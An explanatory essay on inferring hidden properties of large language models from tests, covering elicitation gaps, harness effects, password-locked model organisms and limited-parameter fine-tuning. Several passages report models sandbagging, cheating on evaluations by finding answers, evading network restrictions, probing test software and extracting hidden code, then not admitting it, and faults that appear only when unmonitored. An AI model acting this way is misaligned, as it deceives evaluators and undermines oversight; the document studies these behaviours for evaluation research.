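# Measuring what cannot be observed directly in large AI models: proxy tests and indirect evidence

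## What a test score does and does not say about a model

Developers, governments and outside researchers test large AI models to find out what the models can do. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text one token, or small piece, at a time. In a test, evaluators give a model tasks under fixed conditions and count the successes. But they often want to know what the model could do with better instructions or a little more training, whether it is holding something back, how much it can work out without writing anything down, or how large it is. The count doesn't measure these properties directly, so evaluators have to infer them from what they can observe, and the inference can be wrong.

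In an invented but typical case, a user asks a model for 347 × 682 and tells it to reply with the number alone. It replies 236,454, which is wrong. The user asks again and lets the model write out its working. This time it multiplies 347 by 600, by 80 and by 2, adds the results and gets 236,654, which is right.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain why LLMs can score higher when they write out their steps. A transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, produces each token after one pass through its layers, and many problems with several dependent steps don't fit into a single pass. Writing the steps down gives the model more passes and a place to keep intermediate results. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. LLMs at first did badly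 on several of its tasks, but scores on all of those tasks rose steeply when later researchers simply prompted the models to write their reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought (CoT).

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, asking when their strange failures reflect a deep lack and when they are only superficial. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge" by defining performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats can perform well without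 competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly.

"Capability" refers to competence, meaning what a model can reliably do under some set of conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) counts only the network's architecture and its weights (the numbers set during training) as the model. The wording of the prompt and the rule for picking each token are background conditions, as is most of what engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers, calls its tools and tracks its progress through a task. In a test, the harness also sets the budget of time, tokens or attempts. Every score is therefore a score for a model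 in a harness, even when the headline names only the model.

Harding and Sharadin build their account on the conditional analysis of ability, an old idea in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives one version, in which someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. A trained tennis player miles from any court still has the general ability to serve, though she can't serve right now.

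Whether a language model "tries" to do anything is contentious, so Harding and Sharadin use an explanatory test instead. On their definition, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across questions, its output succeeds if aiming at the task is the best explanation of that output. To check whether it is the best explanation, they suggest testing whether the answer changes when, and only when, something that matters to the task changes. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets 23 + 34 right, but it still says 57 when the numbers change.

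In practice, the evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts to answer, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Refusals are discarded, not counted as failures. Harding and Sharadin warn that if the evaluator discards very many outputs, the remaining ones provide only weak evidence.

### Guessing and fine-tuning

A model that guesses can look capable for a while. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any correct answer an LLM has ever given, but nobody would want to say that it can do mathematics. A parallel case in philosophy is a person who rolls a six with a fair die, who is able to do so in one sense but has no control over the result.

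Repeating a test and setting a threshold for success help rule out lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as within a model's reach only if the model's probability of solving it is above a set floor. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, but the chance of guessing ten in a row is one in 4¹⁰, about one in a million. Allowing many attempts and counting any success has the opposite effect, because even an unreliable model becomes likely to pass. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 63% when *p* is 1% and *k* is 100. Whether this counts as a capability depends on the purpose of the test. A user who can recognise a correct answer can discard the rest. Harding and Sharadin add that for harmful behaviour a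 single success may be enough to worry about, so the threshold has to depend on the stakes.

Partial guessing is harder to spot because the average score can still look good. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that gave a model two versions of the same ordering problem, a chain of "in front of" and "behind" relations presented in different ways. On chains of 1,024 links, GPT-5 got 76.0% of the original versions right, but it got both versions right or both wrong in only 67.0% of pairs. In the remaining third, it solved the problem in one presentation but not the other. On chains of up to 128 links, accuracy was at least 94.0% and results matched across versions in at least 87.9% of pairs, so the model's ability is fairly solid up to that length and patchy beyond it.

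Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a small set of examples or rewards, raises a different problem because it can be unclear whether the model already had the abilities it shows afterward. Suppose a model fails every problem of some kind, then solves most of them after an hour of fine-tuning. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, these are strictly speaking two different models, because fine-tuning changes the weights. But they accept the second model's success as indirect evidence about the first if fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest using the amount of computation needed as a measure of how inaccessible the ability was. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar line between latent capabilities, which prompting or a small change to the model's internal activity can bring out, and absent ones,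 which the model needs training to acquire.

This seems right, but it's a matter of degree. Fifty examples that show a model the expected answer format almost certainly teach it no chemistry, while fifty thousand worked chemistry problems might. In some cases between these, the result alone doesn't show whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

If developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model *would* succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem for their definition, and it is a well-known problem for the conditional analysis in general. The repair they mention is to also ask whether an action that would lead to the result is practically available to the model.

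### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

A model has a capability if it succeeds under *some* set of conditions, so finding one such set is enough to prove the capability. To prove inability, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. There are usually several such explanations. A single failed question may be due to ambiguous wording or a marking script that couldn't read the answer, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

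In a hypothetical test, models with a certain ability pass 60% of the time, because the prompt is mediocre, and models without it pass 2% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 30 (0.60 / 0.02), while a fail divides them by only about 2.5 (0.98 / 0.40). This asymmetry depends on the two pass rates. If a better prompt led models with the ability to pass 99% of the time, a fail would divide the odds by 98 (0.98 / 0.01). If models with the ability still passed 60% of the time, but leaked answers let half of the models without it pass, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.2 (0.60 / 0.50).

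Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training data. Harding and Sharadin recount that GPT-4 did well on a standard set of questions about cause and effect, and that researchers then found it had memorised most of the set. Luck is the easiest exception to deal with, because adding questions reduces its effect. Cheating is harder, because an agent that finds the expected outputs in a folder and copies them will pass every time. A system can also take a shortcut without intending to cheat. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise skin cancer but relied on whether the photograph contained a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

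Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers routinely explain away a model's successes but much more rarely ask whether something incidental caused its failures.

### Five reasons a property may be out of sight

Poor elicitation is the most common reason a model scores below its capability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, sampling or training that an evaluator uses to bring out a capability the model already has. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score in a given test and the score under the best elicitation within a stated budget. The cause of the gap can be quite trivial. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether models track English grammar. They asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two strings.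 Comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because the model didn't also have to judge sentences. In another case, humans had beaten models on deeply nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as the humans or better.

A model may also have a skill that it doesn't show on a test. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model attempts them, without removing the underlying skill. They point out that a little further training easily undoes the effect. Sandbagging means underperforming on a test while retaining the capability and, in the strict sense, doing so deliberately. It is harder to spot than a refusal because a sandbagged answer can look like an honest mistake. The attempt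 test described earlier can miss it. For example, a model that always replied with the true sum plus one would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording did, so it would look like a model that tries to add but can't. Catching it takes other methods.

Some abilities can be too dangerous or too expensive to test directly. Nobody should find out whether a model can design a new pathogen by having it design one, or whether it can talk depressed people into harming themselves by letting it try. A task that would take a skilled person months is expensive rather than dangerous, and few evaluators will run it a hundred times.

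A model does some of its work without writing out any reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can run extra rounds of internal computation before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model favoured "jars", the wrong answer, after a few rounds and switched to "glow sticks", the right one, after more. Someone reading its output would see only the answers, not how the model reached them.

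The last reason is that the developer may not disclose the property. Companies can keep a model's size, its training data and parts of its harness secret. A chatbot may consult a search system without showing the user, so an outsider assumes the model already knew what it has just looked up. How much an evaluator can find out depends largely on their access. Black-box access lets them see only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them see the weights and internal activity.

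Whether testers can intervene inside a model or only prompt it can change what they conclude. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the generators had never seen. At one point in training, intervening directly on the internal activity produced the right image, but an ordinary prompt still did not. A black-box tester would have reported then that the ability was missing. These were toy models, and Park and colleagues hypothesize, but did not show, that large generative models acquire abilities in the same hidden way.

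### Observation, bridging assumption, conclusion

Every inference about a hidden property goes from an observation to a conclusion about something else, and relies on a bridging assumption that links the two. If that assumption is false, the conclusion may be false even when the observation is beyond dispute.

| Observation | Bridging assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets a product wrong when it may write only the number | A model that could multiply would manage it without written steps | The model can't multiply |
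| The model answers 95% of a set of chemistry questions correctly | The answers were not in its training data, and no shortcut yields them | The model can do chemistry of this kind |
| After an hour of fine-tuning, the model solves problems that it used to fail | An hour is too little to teach the skill from nothing | The original model already had the skill |

The first inference plainly fails, as the opening case showed. The other two may or may not hold, and more scores of the same kind won't settle the question. A case in which the rival explanations predict different results can help. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was relying on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote new examples in which those rules give the wrong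 answer, and the model's performance dropped, as Harding and Sharadin relate.

Researchers can agree on a model's test scores and still disagree about what those scores imply about its abilities. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that LLMs matched or beat average human performance on analogy puzzles with strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group accepted the result but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly. Millière and Rathkopf, who review the exchange, find this explanation plausible. It can be tested by giving the models a programming tool to do the counting. If counting was the obstacle, the scores should recover.

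## The elicitation gap

Giving a model a programming tool, as in the letter-string puzzles, is a form of elicitation, and the elicitation gap measures how much difference such help makes. Let *S*(*e*) be the score a model gets under elicitation method *e*, which covers the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. Let *e*₀ be the test as the evaluator ran it, and let *E*(*B*) be all the methods that cost no more than a budget *B*. Then

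gap(*B*) = max *S*(*e*) − *S*(*e*₀), taking the maximum over every *e* in *E*(*B*).

The gap can't be negative, because the test as run must also fit within the budget. Raising the budget can widen the gap but never narrow it, because a larger budget still allows everything a smaller one did.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of maths problems. With an afternoon, an evaluator finds a better prompt that raises the score to 48%. With a week, they add a tool for running code and reach 61%. With a month, they fine-tune the model on 500 worked problems and reach 70%. The elicitation gap is 8, 21 or 30 percentage points, depending on the budget. With no limit, they could train the model until it solved nearly every problem, but by then it would be a different model. The size of the gap is therefore undefined until someone states the budget, which has to cover skilled labour, attempts per question,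 training data and computation as well as money.

The right elicitation budget depends on who might use the model. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, suggested adding a safety margin to test results because the developer may make the model more capable before the next round of testing, or reckless outsiders may do so, particularly if they steal the weights. A thief can fine-tune the model however they like, while an ordinary customer may only be able to change the prompt.

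Nobody can try every method in *E*(*B*), so the best score an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the maximum. If the successes are genuine, the 61% score shows that the model can do at least that well under some conditions, but not how much better it could do. For this reason, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities (*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*). The international network NAAIMES (2026) likewise includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for third-party evaluators on designing tests.

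A measured score can exceed a model's true ability by luck, in which case it is not a lower bound. On 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right will typically score about 5 points above or below its true rate. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 9 points too high by chance. Rerunning the highest-scoring prompt on fresh questions removes this bias.

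A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound on its capabilities, which is much harder to get than a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses two common methods. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, and the other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Either can support an upper bound only with a further assumption, for example that later users won't have more labour or skill available than the evaluators did.

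### Where the gap comes from

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare different sources of the gap. A ten-point gain on a maths test isn't the same improvement as a ten-point gain on a reading test, so they converted gains into training computation. If a model trained with computation *C* does as well with some enhancement as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, maths and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

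| Source of the gap | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | About 10 times the running cost |
| Examples | Putting a few solved problems in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times the running cost |
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% of the original training computation |
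| Memory | Retrieving stored text similar to the text in hand | More than 43 on one word-prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% of training computation |
| Attempts | Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | More than 26 on a maths test | 200 times the running cost, plus about 0.05% of training computation |
| Fine-tuning | Training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% of training computation |

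Davidson and colleagues used results from other people's papers instead of running their own experiments. They could often calculate only a minimum, and they had little confidence in any single figure. An enhancement that improves arithmetic as much as 20 times more training would also doesn't make a model as useful overall as that training would, because many enhancements help only in one domain. The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and asking a current model to think step by step probably helps less if it already does so unprompted. But evaluators worry about the gap because most of these methods cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people who could never train such a model could afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level thought dangerous.

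The sources also interact. Step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, and the result of fine-tuning can depend on how the prompt lays out the problem. Fine-tuning a model on chess games written in one notation doesn't establish how well it would play after training on another.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another in results from 3 September 2026.

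With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

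| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the 37-point difference between them isn't purely an effect of the harness. When both harnesses use the same setting, the difference ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 at low. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra on the adapter, with reasoning set to none, still beat its own best result on the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for max effort.

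OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause five weeks earlier, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in raising its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same explanation.

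If a capability is what a model can reliably do under some set of conditions, the 99.9% score is better evidence of Astra's ability. The adapter gives the model no information about the games. It only lets the model keep using its own earlier reasoning, and the people who set the human baseline could also remember their thinking between moves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, where it built maze solvers and other software for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems fair, since the human players had no such tools.

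The 62.7% score is still a real measurement. It partly reflects how well Astra decides what to write down, which is also an ability. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to manage with visible notes alone. Neither score is an unqualified measure of the model's ability, but the higher one is enough to establish whether the model *can* solve these games.

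A comparison between models should use the same harness for both. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, as it admits, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, though much smaller than the headlines implied.

### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Changing the harness doesn't change the weights, so the model could almost certainly already do whatever it does in the new harness. Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin proposed judging whether the model already had a capability by how much computation the fine-tuning took. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, instead limit how much information the training can add to the model.

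They start with a model straight from its original training and measure its score on a task. They then fine-tune it in full and measure again, and the difference is the performance gap they try to recover. Next they go back to the original model, pick a small number of its parameters at random, and train only those while the rest stay fixed. Repeating this with more and more parameters shows how much of the gap each number recovers:

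recovered share = (score with *k* trained parameters − original score) / (fully fine-tuned score − original score).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 20% to 80%, recovering 50% and 95% of the gap would mean scoring 50% and 77%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered, and the pattern held across several task types and model families.

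A hundred parameters of 32 bits each store only 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as 400 characters of plain English. Choosing the parameters at random also matters, because a careful choice could itself carry information. If a change that small takes a model halfway to its fully fine-tuned score on a broad task, the change is unlikely to contain the skill. More plausibly, it affects which of its existing skills the model uses.

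Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, develop a way to measure in bits what a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on an example, it has to predict the answer. If it gives the right answer probability *p*, the cost is −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Adding up these costs over all *n* examples, and subtracting *n* times the average cost on new questions after training, gives the excess description length (EDL):

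EDL = (sum of the costs during training) − *n* × (average cost on new questions after training).

For instance, a model might give the right answers to four successive examples probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Encoding those answers takes 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 8 in total. If encoding the answer to a new question takes 1 bit after training, four answers would take 4 bits, so the EDL is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. If the answers in the training set were random, the model might memorise them all, but it would do no better on new questions and the expected EDL would be zero.

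Two simplified cases show why this measure should distinguish eliciting from teaching. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already give all three needs only one example to learn which kind of answer the user wants. Teaching a task that depends on many separate pieces of knowledge takes longer. If there are 100 pieces and each example contains one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average for every piece to appear. Each example adds more generalisable information as the model gets close to covering them all, after which further examples are mostly repeats.

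A model may improve quickly at first only because it is learning an answer format, such as "The answer is X", so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also stress that EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. A different learning rate can give a different number of bits for the same task, so there is no universal threshold above which training counts as teaching.

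### What the argument assumes

When training a few parameters is enough to produce a skill, the conclusion that the model already had it depends on assuming that the skill is too complicated to fit into those parameters. This assumption is plausible for solving varied maths problems, but not for following a short rule such as "reply in capital letters", which would fit easily. Some tasks that look hard may also follow a simple rule, which a hundred parameters could teach even if the model had no skill at the task before.

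The argument also assumes that the recovered points reflect the skill. Suppose a model scores 0% on a multiple-choice test because it never answers with a letter, and full fine-tuning raises its score to 50%. A tiny amount of training that only taught it to name one of four letters would raise its score to 25% by guessing, recovering half the gap without showing any knowledge of the subject. Comparing each result with the score of a model that guesses in the right format would show when this has happened.

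Even if both assumptions hold, recovering half the gap is evidence only about that half. The rest might be ability that takes more parameters to bring out, or something that full fine-tuning taught. If training a few parameters achieves nothing, the ability may still be present, because the chosen parameters may have been a poor way of reaching it. The method is easiest to check when researchers already know that the model has the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created password-locked models for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

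Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to behaviour that a model is capable of but rarely shows. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a fraction of the parameters, and divide its score for the behaviour by the score after training all the parameters. For comparison, they repeat this with a model believed not to have the behaviour, or with a different behaviour in the same model. If the target behaviour appears with less training than the comparison, that suggests the model already had it.

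One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with publicly available weights. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training only 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning), the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. The number of trained parameters has to be about right, because with too few the model learned none of the behaviours and with too many it learned all three.

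In another test, Kane and colleagues gave each of five models a hidden fault, such as failing to mention obvious risks, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody was checking. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from normal controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all five from their controls, but without the controls for comparison, it clearly revealed the fault in only four.

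This is weaker evidence about capability than it may look. A few per cent of an adapter's parameters is still far more than a hundred, and enough to hold a good deal of new behaviour, so the inference depends on the comparison with controls rather than on the adapter being too small. The models could also already do everything tested, so the experiments concern what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there, and an auditor can only supply examples of a behaviour they have thought of. A low result for a behaviour nobody has seen before would therefore be hard to interpret.

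### Scores that are too high

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is if the model cheats, and searching for the best elicitation method can increase this error. The formula uses the highest score from any method, even if that method scored well because it made cheating easier. Better tools and more attempts can help a model solve a problem, but they also give it more chances to find the answer file.

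AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. They looked up answers online, got around network restrictions and probed the testing software. More capable models didn't cheat more often. When asked afterwards, the models identified their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. To know whether a success was genuine, evaluators have to check what the model did.

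METR (2026) found out how much can depend on this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same harness, and the result depends on what one does with those attempts:

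| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

For example, a model might make ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, solving three honestly, failing two and cheating on five. Its success rate would be 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would be shorter than 20 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

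METR usually counts cheating as failure. This avoids crediting the model for work it didn't do, but it can also underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. If cheating counts as success, the score is no longer a lower bound. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method also gives a figure of nearly seven working weeks, although the tasks take people a day at most.

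Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them seems like the natural compromise, and it resembles Harding and Sharadin's advice to leave out answers that weren't attempts at the task. But their warning about discarding too much also applies here.

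METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It says the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced different numbers. To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, METR used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the trend having held and on figures from OpenAI, whose model was being tested.

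## Testing elicitation methods on models with a known hidden ability

When an elicitation method reveals no new ability in a model, either the method failed or the model had no hidden ability. Researchers can't tell which with an ordinary model, because they don't know its true ability. So they test the method on a model organism, a model deliberately given a known trait, which in this case is an ability it normally hides.

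*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes how to build a model with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting model solves problems well with the password, but without it appears to try and does badly. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond to this sentence and not to any odd text.

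The score with the password is the ground truth. The same weights produce both scores, and the password contains no hint about how to solve anything, so the model must already have the ability it shows when the password is present. A French–English dictionary in the prompt, by contrast, would supply part of the ability to translate. The score with the password is still only a lower bound on the model's ability, since extra training might raise it, but it shows how much the lock is hiding. Researchers can then measure how much of that hidden ability they can recover without the password.

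### The share recovered

The usual measure is

share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score).

Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of coding problems without the password and 52% with it. An elicitation method that doesn't use the password raises the score to 42%. The method recovers (42 − 12) / (52 − 12) = 30/40, or 75%, of the gap. A value of 0 means the method didn't change the score, and a value of 1 means it closed the gap. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses the same formula.

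This measure is similar to the recovered share that Donoway and colleagues calculated, but it uses a different top score. They compared each result with the score after full fine-tuning, which might have taught the model something new. A password-locked model reaches its top score when given the password, with no further training.

The share can fall below 0 or rise above 100%, and it is unreliable when the gap is small. If luck adds 4 points to the elicited score in the example above, the share rises by 10 percentage points. If the gap were 8 points instead of 40, the same 4 points would raise the share by 50 percentage points. Guessing can also inflate both the share and Donoway and colleagues' measure, because a model that has learned to pick wrong answers gains points just by choosing at random.

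### What fine-tuning recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated without the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
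| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

The study used separate problems for locking the model, eliciting the ability and running the final test, so a model couldn't score higher on the test by remembering answers.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because an MMLU answer is one letter out of four, which carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise, while a written solution shows the model in detail what kind of work the trainer wants. On the code explanations, fine-tuning on reference explanations stayed well below the score with the password, however many demonstrations it used. This is probably because the strong model for that task had learned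 partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which training rewards a model's successful attempts, and RL worked better there than fine-tuning on the reference explanations.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below its level with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. These results suggest that such a test could substantially underestimate what a model can do.

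Unlocking one skill usually unlocked others. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one area of maths did as well across all of maths as models trained on demonstrations from every area. In a model locked on both coding and maths, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. This mostly held even when each area had its own password, although the results for MMLU varied by subject, and the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with. If the same were true of real models, an evaluator could train on a harmless subject to bring out ability in a dangerous one. However, the demonstrations had to come from an area that was part of the lock. The locks also spread to subjects that had not been chosen for locking, and demonstrations from those subjects did not undo the locks any faster.

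Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of RL for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can recognise a correct answer. In one of them, expert iteration, the locked model attempts 640 problems, a program marks the attempts, and the best 64 become training examples for the next round. Over 50 rounds this recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations. It did worse on maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. A locked model that solves 5% of problems produces about 32 successes per round, while one that solves one in 10,000 produces about three over all 50 rounds. RL recovered nothing from a model that had learned to output random tokens when locked.

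### Harder locks and other methods

Outside evaluators often don't have the access that fine-tuning requires, so it matters whether less demanding methods work. Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they warned that these models were a poor test of prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting methods and activation steering with fine-tuning. The prompting methods included few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. Activation steering changes the model's internal activity as it runs, typically by adding a fixed set of numbers at one layer.

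They also built a tougher model organism by adding circuit-breaking to the password lock. Circuit-breaking retrains a model to move its internal activity away from its original pattern, in this case whenever the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model organism, but steering didn't. On a coding task, only fine-tuning brought it out in the circuit-broken models. Combining methods tended to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

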